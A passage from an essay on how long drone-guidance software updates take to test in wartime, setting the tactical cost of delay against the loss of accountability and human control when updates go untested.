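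Testers need about 300 faultless flights to show that a drone's guidance fails less than 1 per cent of the time. At 20 flights a day this takes 15 days, which is at most half of the 30 to 40 days Molloy gives for the enemy to develop a countermeasure. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 faultless flights, or 150 days. By then the enemy would probably have a countermeasure, and the test conditions would no longer match those at the front.

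Some of this testing can go much faster. Testers can run a new recognition model on thousands of stored videos overnight and count the vehicles that the old model recognised but the new one misses. They still need real flights to find out whether the drone reaches its target, and stored videos cannot contain camouflage the enemy has not yet used. A reasonable compromise might be to run the stored videos for every update and reserve long flight tests for larger updates.

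### What a delay costs

Ukraine has the clearest reason to avoid delay. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the defence ministry's rules ban fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, but that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told the outlet that a country facing an existential threat will use "whatever means possible". Even so, LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol in November.

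An example with invented figures shows the case for speed. A brigade makes 20 successful strikes a day, and a good update would raise this to 25. Testing a good update for 15 days before using it therefore means 75 fewer strikes. One update in five is bad and cuts the rate to ten a day for five days, until the crews notice and go back to the old version. If the brigade skips the test, it gains 75 strikes four times out of five and loses 50 the other time, an average gain of 50 per update. Keeping the old version is also risky, because its test results may date from before the enemy's latest countermeasure.

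In this calculation, the only harm from a bad update is that drones miss. If an update makes them attack ambulances or the brigade's own vehicles, extra strikes elsewhere do not make up for it. The case for skipping a test is therefore much stronger for software that follows a chosen tank than for software that chooses what to attack.

The ICRC argues that testing and reliability make human control meaningful. Commanders can be accountable for an attack if they could foresee its likely effects. With an autonomous weapon, much of their ability to do so comes from tests and training. An untested update makes part of that knowledge unreliable, even though the commander gives the same order and the weapon looks the same.

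Responsibility doesn't necessarily disappear in such a case. A commander who knowingly uses an untested version on a crowded road can be blamed for taking the risk, and so can an official who released it without a warning. A crew that didn't know about the update couldn't choose whether to take that risk. The argument is therefore strongest against updates made without telling the operators.

Having a person approve each attack may not make up for missing tests. Hoskins calls a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests he overstates this, since reliance on AI advice varied with experience and task difficulty. Still, an operator with two seconds of blurred video cannot repeat a test team's work.

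In industry, delay means lost business. VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, opposed compulsory outside assessment while the EU was drafting the Machinery Regulation. A small robot maker may struggle to pay for repeated assessments, and a slow assessment could delay an update that prevents injuries. But foreign competitors must meet the same requirements to sell their machines in the EU, whereas an army that tests its drones carefully cannot make its enemy do the same.
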